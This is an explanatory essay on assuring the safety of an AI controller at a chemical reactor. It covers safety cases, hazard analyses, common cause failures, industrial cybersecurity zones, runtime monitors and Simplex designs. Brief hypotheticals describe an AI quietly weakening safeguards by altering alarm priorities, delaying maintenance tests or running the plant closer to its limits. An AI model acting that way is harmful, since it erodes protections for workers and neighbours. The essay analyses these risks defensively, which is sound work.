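Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter and writing them in-house, with a major role for operators and maintenance staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would argue that the risks were under control instead of starting from the assumption that the system was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

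Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, accept that bias is a danger. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they recommend a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Engineers using it look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false, then investigate each one and record the result. They can also write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion.

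A countercase for the reactor would claim that the vessel can burst even if the alarm, the trip and the relief valve all work. To support that claim, an engineer would have to ask what could cause a runaway too large for the relief valve. That question leads fairly directly to unreacted feed, which the original assurance case never mentioned.

Looking for counter-evidence also helps engineers choose better tests. Evidence $E$ supports a claim $C$ only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

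$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the learned controller can safely handle feed with a high inhibitor content. A month of normal production then passes without trouble. A good controller would certainly produce that result, but a bad one would too, perhaps 95% of the time, because high-inhibitor feed is rare. The reviewer's confidence should therefore rise only to about 51%. The engineers then simulate 20 batches of high-inhibitor feed, and the controller handles them all safely. If a bad controller would mishandle one such batch in five, it would have about a 1% chance of getting through all 20, so the reviewer's confidence should rise to about 99%. Most assurance cases would nevertheless give more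 space to the month of production than to the 20 simulations.

Putting a number on confidence in a whole argument is much harder. NASA (2016) examined proposed methods for this and found little evidence that they work. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only after judging the argument itself to be sound, which avoids some of the difficulties.

The Nimrod case also shows that recording doubts is not enough. BAE Systems had marked H73 as open, and it often added only a vague recommendation for further work to such entries, but the safety case was signed anyway. A plant that adopts Assurance 2.0 therefore needs a rule for handling unresolved doubts. For the reactor, the rule could be that nobody may switch on the learned controller while there is unresolved doubt about whether the vessel can burst.

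### Independent challenge

Defenders of safety cases also rely on independent reviewers to catch what the authors miss. In reply to Leveson's argument, Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator. This is a reasonable point because commercial flying is very safe, but aviation has many other protections, so a low accident rate does not show that these engineers are unbiased. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed after the design process had failed to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

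The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports, and that it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting.

*MASSC Issue 3* summarises an argument by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that writing a safety case and criticising one require different skills, and that organisations often overlook the skills needed for criticism. In his speech, Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An independent reviewer of the reactor would need enough time to read the hazard study, access to the operators, and authority to delay the project.

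Another defence is that critics have not shown that anything else works better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept confirmation bias as a credible concern, but argue that people could question whether any safety activity is effective and worth the cost, and that nobody has answered this for most of them.

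Assurance cases matter most for new technology. A regulator can check a conventional relief valve against detailed rules based on decades of accidents, but a learned controller has no comparable history. Without an assurance case, the regulator would have to write rules for a technology it does not yet understand, or trust the supplier. Other people can at least challenge an explicit argument, which is a good reason to ask for one, but this does not show that the argument will be right.

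### How much hazard analyses miss

The military manual's example of a good safety argument includes a claim that flying orders deal with the aircraft's hazards. The manual notes that this claim assumes somebody has identified all the credible hazards, and that the safety case has to justify that assumption elsewhere. "All identified hazards are under control" is much weaker than it sounds, because a team could make it true by identifying very few hazards.

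A documented hazard analysis does not necessarily show that a plant is safe. The manual lists problems that HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, has found in poor safety cases. Some left out major hazards because nobody had identified them. Others dealt badly with software or human behaviour.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute all such accidents to the earlier work of deciding what those requirements should be, which includes analyzing hazards and describing the aircraft's environment. They don't give the number of accidents. Aviation also spends unusually heavily on verification, so a chemical plant might have more accidents caused by verification failures. But if the pattern holds even roughly for plants, a better list of hazards will improve safety more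 than additional tests of the trip.

A second analysis often finds something new. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a team that applied STPA to two AI systems, one that monitored drug prescriptions and one that recognised faces for the criminal justice system. In both cases, the team found previously unrecognised hazards involving people and organisations. This supports analysing the wider system, but it doesn't show that STPA was responsible, because another team new to the systems might have found some of the same hazards with a HAZOP.

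A fair comparison of methods needs teams with similar skills to analyse the same plant for the same length of time. It also needs a common unit for counting, because each method divides an accident differently. For the burst vessel caused by high-inhibitor feed, a HAZOP team might record three rows, under feed composition, low temperature and low coolant flow. An STPA team might record one hazard and several unsafe control actions. A team analysing failure modes might record nothing, because every component works. Comparing the totals would show little about which team understood the accident.

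A team can also find a hazard without dealing with it. Anyone who scored the Nimrod study by the hazards it listed would have given it credit for H73. A comparison should therefore also cover whether each team described the safeguards correctly and judged the risk sensibly.

A plant can estimate what its own study has missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams analyse the reactor separately and then match their accident scenarios. If the first team finds $n_1$, the second finds $n_2$ and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

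$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 35, with 28 in common. The estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 47 different scenarios, so about three are probably missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If both teams used the same checklist, their lists might have 34 scenarios in common. The estimated total would then be about 41, the number they had already found, so the study would appear complete even if both teams had overlooked the feed supplier. A large estimate of missing scenarios is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that the list is complete.

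### Assuming that the AI can produce any output

With learned systems, analysts may also be unable to list in advance all the ways a model can go wrong. They can instead assume that the model may produce any output at any time, then work out what the plant would do. Bloomfield and Rushby call this attitude a pure "dependability perspective", in which the assurance case does not rely on the AI behaving well. They compare it with how engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin.

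The reactor's learned controller sets only the positions of the coolant valve and the feed valve. An analyst can first examine the extreme positions, with the reactor initially in normal production at 150 °C and 50 kg of unreacted feed in the vessel.

| Coolant valve | Feed valve | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Fully open | The temperature rises quickly, and the trip has to act in time |
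| Fully open | Fully open | The reactor cools and unreacted feed builds up without a high-temperature alarm |
| Closed | Closed | The remaining feed reacts with no cooling, so the temperature rises although the trip has nothing left to shut off |
| Fully open | Closed | Production stops, and the operators have to restart a cold reactor |

The analyst doesn't need to know why the controller would choose any of these positions. The cause could be an inaccurate sensor, unfamiliar feed, a retrained model or an attacker. This part of the analysis still applies even if the supplier replaces the whole model, provided that the new model operates the same valves. The second row also covers the build-up of unreacted feed.

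However, checking one output at a time misses dangerous sequences. Suppose the controller sets the coolant valve to 70% open, a normal position for full production. The reactor cools slightly, and feed enters at 0.5 kg a second but reacts at only 0.2 kg a second. After about 14 minutes, the vessel holds 300 kg of unreacted feed, the most the relief valve can handle. The controller then sets the coolant valve to 40%, a normal position for low production. The reactor warms up, the feed reacts and the vessel bursts. Either position would have been acceptable from the normal starting state, but the reactor was no longer in that state when the controller moved the valve to 40%.

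Nobody can check every sequence separately. With ten positions for each valve and one command a minute, there are $10^{28}$ possible sequences in 14 minutes. The analyst can instead follow the quantity that makes a sequence dangerous. Unreacted feed cannot build up faster than feed enters, so the amount after $t$ seconds satisfies

$$M(t) \le M_0 + F_{\max}\,t$$

where $M_0$ is the amount at the start and $F_{\max}$ is the highest possible feed rate. With 50 kg at the start and at most 1 kg a second entering, the vessel cannot reach 300 kg in less than 250 seconds. This is true of every sequence, including those that nobody has imagined. A safeguard therefore has about four minutes to notice a build-up and shut off the feed.

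The analyst still has to know that unreacted feed matters. The method accounts for unknown behaviour by the AI but not by the plant. For instance, it would not have revealed that ethylbenzene reacts with the catalyst used at Moerdijk.

The method also cannot show how often the controller will go wrong, so the plant still needs evidence of that. The reactor's calculation assumed that the controller would cause a dangerous upset once in ten years. A controller that really could do anything might cause one every day, and the vessel would then burst 3,650 times as often as the company's target permits.

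The assumption is also much less useful for AI that communicates with people. Two valves have a limited range of positions, but a language model that advises the operators can write almost anything, and the effect depends on whether they believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby think analysts can anticipate the hazards of an AI system with a specific function, but that this is much harder for general-purpose models, which people may use for many different tasks. They suggest imagining how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the same role. At the reactor, the team could ask what a careless adviser might tell an operator during a difficult start-up, or what a dishonest one might leave out. This should produce a useful but incomplete list of hazards, since an AI can also make mistakes that no person would.

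### Hazard analyses written by AI

Language models can now produce much of a hazard analysis, and some British companies use them for this. Researchers have tested them on HAZOP, STPA and consumer product risk assessment. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on these trials and on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

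These tools can produce a great deal of text. In the trail app study by Hong and colleagues, the first list had about 23 times as many entries as the merged list. The study did not compare the results with a known list of the app's hazards, so it cannot show how many were missing. A reviewer who received such a long list for a chemical plant might well think it thorough, even though its length is not evidence that it is complete.

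Better software can prevent some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool in which conventional code controls the structure of the analysis and a language model supplies the content. For each control action, the code creates an entry for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed. For the reactor, the tool would create all 64 entries. The code also links every loss to the related hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints.

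This guarantees that the form is complete, but not that the answers are right. The model can still mark an entry as not applicable when it does apply, or fill it with a plausible but wrong answer. For example, it could write that high coolant flow is always safe, and the finished table would have no gap to alert a reviewer. The code also can't make up for a controller that the team left out of the control structure.

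If the teams doing the analysis and the review rely on the same language model, they are likely to produce similar lists with the same omissions. By the ecologists' formula, their agreement would make the study look more complete than it is. At least one team should therefore write its own list before seeing any suggestions from a model.

The larger change is that AI makes a detailed, coherent hazard study weaker evidence that the people behind it understand the plant. Companies used to need engineers with that understanding to write such a study, although the Nimrod safety case showed that the document was never a reliable sign of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI can produce safety documents that appear coherent although nobody understands them. They propose testing understanding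 directly. The person who approves a system would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

A reviewer could ask the reactor's manager what would happen if the inhibitor content of the feed doubled, or which safeguards would still work if the controller's temperature sensor read low. The manager should be able to work out the answer without looking it up in the hazard study. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, one of which involved a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Working through the questions led them to change the system's design as well as the safety argument. They have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers, so it is unclear how well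 they would distinguish someone who understands the reactor from someone who has rehearsed the answers.

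## Do the protective layers stay independent of the AI?

An AI can weaken a safeguard it cannot access by changing how often the safeguard has to act, what data people rely on, or when technicians test it. Denying the learned controller access to the trip therefore does not make the trip fully independent of the controller.

### Weakening a safeguard without touching it

Plants often install advanced control to run closer to a limit, where production is higher. A controller that holds the temperature steadier lets them raise the setpoint, but even a small increase can make alarms much more frequent. Suppose the reactor's highest temperature each day follows a normal distribution around 150 °C, with a standard deviation of 4.34 °C. It then reaches the 165 °C alarm about 0.1 times a year, as the original calculation assumed. With the setpoint at 152 °C, it would reach the alarm about 0.5 times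 a year.

A learned controller that reduced the spread by a fifth could run the reactor at 153 °C with no more upsets than before, which is a good reason to install one. But an unfamiliar feed might return the spread to its old level. At 153 °C, the reactor would then reach the alarm about once a year, ten times the rate assumed in the calculation. These figures only illustrate how quickly a small change can use up the margin, because many real upsets start with a failed pump or a stuck valve, which a normal distribution describes badly.

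Shared data is harder to notice than a shared sensor. The earlier HAZOP led the plant to give the trip its own sensor. But the plant might later install a model that estimates the reactor's temperature from several instruments, and feed its smoother signal to both the controller and the alarm. A wrong estimate could then cause the controller to overheat the reactor and also keep the alarm from sounding.

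AI can also affect maintenance. Koelemij lists delayed maintenance and altered alarm priorities among the small steps by which a manipulated AI could reduce a plant's safety margin. An AI with a badly chosen objective could make the same changes. Delaying tests matters because the trip's valve may stick at any time, and nobody will know until the next test or demand. If such faults appear at a low, steady rate, the average chance that the trip is broken is roughly proportional to the time between tests.

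Suppose a maintenance model recommends testing the trip and the relief valve every two years instead of every year because past tests found no faults, and the planner agrees. The trip's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.04 to about 0.08 and the relief valve's from 0.01 to about 0.02, so the vessel bursts four times as often. A firewall would not have prevented this, because the model only wrote a report.

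### The reactor calculation with more upsets

The trip's original risk reduction factor of 25 is the burst frequency without the trip divided by the company's target:

$$\text{required factor} = \frac{w_{IE} \times p_{\text{operator}} \times p_{\text{relief valve}}}{4 \times 10^{-6}}$$

Here $w_{IE}$ is the number of upsets a year. The relief valve still fails on one demand in a hundred in every row below.

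| Situation | Upsets per year | Chance that the operator fails | Factor the trip needs | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | SIL 1 |
| The AI runs the reactor closer to its limit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 125 | SIL 2 |
| The AI also drives the alarm | 0.5 | 1 | 1,250 | SIL 3 |

In the last row, the operator gets no credit because the alarm may fail for the same reason that the reactor overheated. Losing that credit multiplies the requirement by ten, compared with five for the extra upsets.

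If the plant keeps its old trip, the vessel bursts about once in 50,000 years in the second row and once in 5,000 years in the third, compared with the target of once in 250,000 years. A better trip is also harder to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a trip reduces risk by a factor of 1,250 takes about 3,700 tests without a failure, compared with 75 for the original trip.

A good controller might instead reduce the number of upsets, but the plant can claim little of that benefit because IEC 61511 does not let it claim a rate below about 0.088 dangerous failures a year. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, explain that this limit applies to the whole control function. In their example, a sensor, a logic unit and a valve fail dangerously 3.5, 1.5 and 5 times per million hours. Each rate is below the limit of 10, but together they reach it. A supplier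 therefore cannot claim a rate below the limit by counting only its model's failures and leaving out those of the valve that the model moves.

### Two safeguards, one cause

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A common cause failure is one fault or event that disables several safeguards at once, such as a power cut, a corrosive impurity or a technician making the same mistake twice.

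Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures has a shared cause. If two safeguards each fail with probability $p$, both fail with a probability of about

$$\beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

Two independent safeguards that each fail on one demand in 100 will both fail on one demand in 10,000. If 5% of their failures have a shared cause, the probability that both fail is $0.0005 + 0.00009$, or about 0.0006. That is about six times the probability for independent safeguards, and the shared failures account for most of it.

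Five per cent may also be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Industry handbooks had assumed a beta factor of 5% to 7%, but based on the failures found, the report suggested 11% for relief valves, 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for process sensors and 20% for fire dampers. The installations varied widely, and some had no common cause failures for certain equipment types. The PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values using more operating experience.

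These figures matter if the reactor's owner installs a second, identical trip to reach the higher factors. Each trip fails on 4% of demands, and either one can stop the feed.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both trips fail | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 | 625 |
| 5% | 0.0034 | 290 |
| 15% | 0.0072 | 140 |
| 20% | 0.0090 | 111 |

At 15%, the two trips together barely provide the factor of 125 that the reactor needs when upsets rise to 0.5 a year, and at 20% they provide less than that. They could not provide a factor of 1,250 even if they were fully independent.

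Hauge and colleagues counted failures among components of the same kind, so their percentages do not apply directly to a trip and a relief valve. Different kinds of device should share fewer causes of failure, but even a few matter. Suppose that 5% of the relief valve's failures come from a sticky deposit that also jams the trip's shut-off valve. With the original 0.1 upsets a year, the trip has to act 0.01 times a year, and the deposit disables both safeguards on 0.05% of those occasions. That alone would burst the vessel 5 times in a million years, which exceeds the target of 4. Improving the trip's sensor or logic would not lower this rate, so the plant would have to deal with the deposit.

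### Buncefield

Safeguards can also fail together because the same people look after them. Early on 11 December 2005, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, and the petrol vapour exploded. *Buncefield* is the official account of the underlying causes. It comes from the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly enforced Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations.

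A gauge measured the level in Tank 912, displayed it in the control room, and drove three alarms set at successively higher levels. An independent high-level switch was set above all three. It had its own alarm and could close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so none of the alarms sounded. The switch did not act either, because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour cloud exploded just after 6:01. The explosion injured over 40 people. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

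The three alarms all depended on one gauge, and supervisors used them to control routine filling, so they were part of normal operation. When storage space was short, supervisors sometimes let the level rise past the second alarm, and occasionally past the third. Someone counting safeguards on a drawing could still have found four, the three alarms and a switch.

The gauge and the switch failed for different technical reasons, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. The contractor's staff thought the switch's padlock was there to prevent tampering, because the manufacturer had not explained the padlock's purpose. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about 50 times a year, and nobody had established why. Supervisors often freed it themselves without recording the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often this happened. The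 COMAH Competent Authority points out that each system's unreliability made the depot depend more heavily on the other. The beta-factor model would have been little help here, because the switch probably would not have worked on any night.

The depot was also under growing pressure, as the amount of fuel passing through it had increased fourfold since the late 1960s. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors.

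Buncefield had no AI, but a plant with AI could repeat most of this. A learned controller may increase throughput in the same way, and one supplier may look after both the controller and the trip's instruments. AI might also have helped. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when fuel was arriving but the level reading did not change, and an advisory model could make the same comparison across a whole site.

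### Attackers choose the combination

Common cause calculations assume that failures follow a statistical pattern. The British standards body's guide *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (BSI, 2025) lists this among the assumptions that safety engineers should question, because past failure rates for components do not describe the behaviour of an attacker, who looks for the combination of failures that causes the accident.

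Suppose the same engineering workstation can change the learned controller, the alarm and the trip. One successful intrusion could then cause an upset and disable two of the three safeguards against it, leaving only the relief valve. If that happened once in 1,000 years, the vessel would burst once in 100,000 years, two and a half times the target frequency. To meet the target, the plant would have to show that such an intrusion happens less than once in 2,500 years, and no data could support that figure.

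The 2017 Triton attack showed that attackers can reach safety controllers. The attackers entered a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to configure its safety instrumented system, and communicated with the safety controllers from there. According to Srinivasan and Karimi, the attack caused an accidental shutdown rather than an explosion. But it undermined the common belief that the safety system will prevent damage even if an attacker controls everything else. They add that integrated designs increase this risk, especially when combined with remote access.

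The relief valve has no software to reprogram, but it still depends on the vessel holding no more than 300 kg of unreacted feed. If only the learned controller enforces that limit, an attacker who controls the model can defeat the relief valve too. This is another reason to put the limit in separate, fixed logic.

### Zones, conduits and one-way links

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, gives plants a method for defining the security side of the boundary. Engineers divide the equipment into zones, groups with the same security needs. Communication between zones must pass through a conduit, a defined connection with its own protections. They then assign each zone a target Security Level from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). A Security Level is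 not a failure probability, so engineers can't use it in the reactor's calculation.

The reactor might have these zones:

| Zone | Contents | What may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The trip's sensor, logic and valve, and a workstation used for nothing else | Changes that an authorised engineer makes on site |
| Control | The learned controller, conventional controllers, operator screens | Readings from the safety zone, operator commands, approved model versions |
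| Plant data | Archive of past readings, maintenance forecaster | Readings from the control zone |
| Supplier | Computers that retrain the model | Copies of the archive |

*Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy Capula, recommends starting from the hazard. For the overheated reactor, the team would ask which attacks could cause the overheating, what Security Level they call for, which protections would achieve that level, and what evidence shows that the protections work. A plant that doesn't start from the hazard might protect its business records more carefully than the reactor's trip.

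Some plants use a data diode, a device whose hardware can send data in only one direction, to enforce the outward data flow that CISA prefers. On the reactor, one diode could carry readings from the safety zone to the control zone, and another could carry them from there to the plant data zone.

Training data for the learned controller can leave through a diode too, but the retrained model has to come back in. That return path needs a person to check that the file is the version the plant tested, and a record of the decision. BSI also warns against relying on network defences alone, because attackers can get in by other means, such as physical access to equipment. A technician's laptop or memory stick can bypass every zone in the table if nobody lists it as a conduit.

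### What British inspectors use

Since 2017, HSE's inspectors have used HSE guidance OG86 to judge the security of control systems at major hazard sites. Capula reports that HSE would move to IEC 62443 from 1 April 2026 for top-tier sites that need enhanced security. Top-tier sites hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances.

HSE's own publications do not clearly confirm that date. In January 2026, HSE's web page on cyber security still named OG86 and did not mention IEC 62443. The best official evidence for the change is *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443: A change in regulatory benchmark*, a talk by two of HSE's principal specialist inspectors (Evans and Buttrick, 2025). In September 2026, a webinar notice from the consultancy exida, *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026), described the transition as still under way. Capula's paper is dated February 2026 but refers to the April deadline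 as already past. The change seems real, but a plant should ask its inspector when it applies and to which systems.

### Evidence of independence

To show that the reactor's safeguards are independent of the AI, the plant would need at least the following:

- a drawing that follows each safeguard from sensor to valve, including its power, compressed air, network and engineering workstation;
- a test in which someone uses the AI's own account to try to change the alarm and trip settings, and fails;
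- a record of how often the reactor approached 165 °C before and after the AI took control;
- the actual dates of trip and relief valve tests, to compare with the intervals that the calculation assumes;
- the names of the firms and teams that maintain each safeguard, and of anyone who works on more than one.

The access test is easy to run and its result is clear, but the plant has to repeat it after every software change. The demand record takes much longer to give a clear result. If upsets have risen to 0.5 a year, there is a 37% chance that none will happen in the first two years. The plant should therefore count smaller deviations as well. Under the normal distribution used earlier, raising the setpoint from 150 °C to 152 °C increases the number of days above 160 °C from about 4 to about 12 a year, which operators could notice within a year.

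Plants often lack even a drawing that shows their protective layers are independent. After Buncefield, HSE collected 15 layer of protection studies from companies that stored fuel and similar liquids. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found that many failed to show that the layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or logic unit. In 11 of the 15, both main layers were alarms that needed an operator to respond.

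One company claimed three layers with failure probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42, which multiply to about 0.05. The 0.3 was for alarms from the tank's gauge, but the company had already counted gauge failure as one of the ways an overflow could start. Without those alarms, the other two layers would both fail about 17% of the time when the gauge sticks. Even that figure assumes the two are independent, and the reviewers thought the layers had too many parts in common to be effective.

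Industry and regulators then published detailed guidance, and companies submitted new studies. Chambers and Pearson report that reviewers again found dependencies treated inconsistently. They add that two alarm layers may depend on the same operator or valve. A company can in principle argue that a shared part fails too rarely to matter, but Chambers and Pearson expect this to be hard to demonstrate.

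Evidence on security was no better when HSE first looked for it. HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* covers visits to volunteer companies between November 2017 and May 2018. None of the companies had fully met all the objectives, and controls on access to networks and data were inconsistent. The guidance was then only about a year old, so many of them may have improved since. But HSE expected companies that had not volunteered to do worse on average.

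None of these reviews covered learned controllers or gave the percentage of plants that could prove independence. They do show that companies claimed independence without adequate evidence soon after a major explosion, in studies they knew the regulator would read. A plant that adds AI has more to prove, because each new version of the model can change the demands on the safeguards without any change to the drawing.

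## Can the limits of safe AI operation be stated and enforced?

A plant can protect its safeguards from a new model version by restricting when the learned controller runs and which commands it can send. Engineers can usually specify what the reactor can withstand, but it is much harder to specify the conditions under which the model works, because they depend on the data it learned from.

### Normal readings in an unfamiliar combination

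The reactor's safe operating limits, such as 180 °C and 300 kg of unreacted feed, follow from the chemistry, the strength of the vessel and the size of the relief valve. They therefore stay the same when the supplier retrains the model.

The AI's operating domain can change with every version. NCC Group notes that a model usually performs best in the conditions most common in its training data. A description of the domain must therefore cover how often conditions occur as well as the range of each reading. Developers also face a trade-off between data concentrated on normal production, which may make the model more accurate there, and more varied data, which may help it handle changes in the plant.

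The reactor can leave the domain while every reading looks normal:

| Reading | Permitted range | Usual value at this feed rate | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 140 to 165 °C | 150 °C | 150 °C |
| Feed rate | 0.2 to 1.0 kg a second | 0.8 kg a second | 0.8 kg a second |
| Coolant flow | 20% to 100% | 80% | 35% |

In the training data, a high feed rate always came with a high coolant flow, because the reaction released a lot of heat. A reactor that stays at 150 °C with less than half the usual coolant is probably reacting less than half of its feed. If heat removal is roughly proportional to coolant flow, about 0.45 kg of unreacted feed builds up every second. The vessel then goes from 50 kg to its 300 kg limit in about nine minutes.

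A simple statistic can detect this combination. Let $z_F$ and $z_C$ be the distances of the feed rate and the coolant flow from their averages, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The squared distance from normal operation is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_F^2 - 2\rho z_F z_C + z_C^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the correlation between feed rate and coolant flow is 0.95. If both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is about 2.3, which is unremarkable. If the feed rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the coolant flow is 1.5 below, $D^2$ is 90. For normally distributed data, $D^2$ would exceed 13.8 for only one pair of readings in a thousand.

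The statistic works here because the plant measures both quantities and they normally rise and fall together. It would not detect an inhibitor in the feed until the inhibitor changed one of the readings.

### What a monitor can check

A monitor is a separate function that checks the AI's inputs or outputs and can block or replace them. NCC Group distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of monitor | What it checks | Example at the reactor | Main weakness |
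|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the AI's inputs are within its domain | Steady production, approved feed, sensors that agree | The domain may be too complex to describe |
| Health | Signs of uncertainty inside the model | A low confidence score | The score comes from the model under suspicion |
| Behaviour | The AI's outputs | Coolant valve at least 30% open while feed flows | Tight limits remove some of the benefit of using AI |

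NCC Group warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. It also advises plants not to rely heavily on monitors designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

In its design, monitors keep the AI within an operational envelope that is inside both a safe region and an effective region. A reactor warming up empty is safe, but it may be outside the effective region because the controller may never have learned to run an empty reactor. The controller might also hold a setpoint of 178 °C accurately, which would be effective but leave almost no margin before the trip. The monitors have to intervene in both cases.

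Limits on values and rates of change take only a few lines of conventional code. For example, the monitor could block any command that moves the coolant valve by more than five percentage points a minute. But such limits can allow a dangerous sequence of ordinary commands, such as the earlier one that filled a cool reactor with feed and then warmed it.

The monitor has to predict whether the reactor could still reach a safe state if the controller took the most dangerous actions it could until the next check. Suppose the monitor checks the unreacted feed every ten seconds, and the feed valve takes four seconds to close. At the highest feed rate of 1 kg a second, 14 kg could enter between one check and the valve closing after the next. To stay within a limit of 300 kg, the monitor therefore has to close the valve once it estimates that the vessel holds more than 286 kg, or earlier if that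 estimate is uncertain.

### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose the temperature is rising by 3 °C a minute. The monitor has to prevent the reactor from reaching the 180 °C trip, but its fallback, a conventional temperature loop, needs four minutes to stop the rise. The latest switching temperature is

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\text{trip}} - r\,t = 180 - 3 \times 4 = 168\ \text{°C}$$

where $r$ is the heating rate and $t$ is the time the fallback needs. This is optimistic. The table adds one complication at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

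| Assumption added | Latest switching temperature |
|---|---|
| Heating stays at 3 °C a minute | 168 °C |
| The sensor reads 2 °C low | 166 °C |
| The monitor checks only every 30 seconds | 164.5 °C |
| The heating rate doubles every four minutes, as it might in a runaway | 157.6 °C |

The 158 °C threshold suggested earlier would therefore trigger the switch slightly too late in the worst of these cases. However, if the reactor's highest daily temperature varies as assumed earlier, lowering the threshold to 157.6 °C would trigger a switch on about 15 days a year, usually when there is no danger. The monitor can avoid most of these unnecessary switches by using the heating rate as well as the temperature, allowing 160 °C when the temperature is steady but not when it is climbing quickly.

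The fallback also has to suit the state of the reactor. If the vessel is cold and full of unreacted feed, a conventional temperature loop would reduce the coolant to warm it, which could cause the runaway that the monitor is meant to prevent. The monitor should instead close the feed valve and keep cooling. Testing the fallback only on a hot reactor would not reveal this problem.

NCC Group expects most AI systems to hand over to a person, because a plant with a conventional system that could do the same job would probably use it instead of AI. The reactor is an easier case because its fallback only has to bring the vessel to a safe state, not match the AI's efficiency.

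### Simplex designs

In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers can verify takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. In the usual version, the safety layer may not use any information from machine learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that rule for self-driving vehicles and proves under what conditions this preserves the original guarantee.

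In their design, the safety layer can reject an action, explain which constraint it violated and ask the learned layer to try again. If the new action also fails the check, the safety layer uses its own action instead. Bansal and colleagues prove that the result is always safe, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available. The proof is short because these assumptions already contain most of what it has to show. At the reactor, engineers would have to show that the monitor always acts early enough to prevent a runaway.

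A safety layer can also use the output of a learned function. The vehicle's safety layer backs up the learned obstacle detector by detecting obstacles with a laser scanner and conventional geometry. It may also use the learned lane detector to avoid braking for an obstacle in another lane, provided that neither learned function depends on the other's output. If the obstacle detector alone fails, the safety layer still protects the vehicle.

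Under this condition, the safety layer cannot use anything upstream of the function it backs up. Suppose the reactor's monitor backs up a learned estimate of unreacted feed. The monitor could use a separate model that identifies the grade of feed, as long as neither model uses the other's result. It could not use a learned temperature signal that also goes into the estimate, because an error in that signal could make both the monitor and the estimate wrong.

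The guarantee doesn't cover a failure of both learned functions. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error causes an unsafe action directly, $f_2$ the chance that an obstacle error does so when nothing stops it, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both functions are wrong, the chance of an unsafe action is

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

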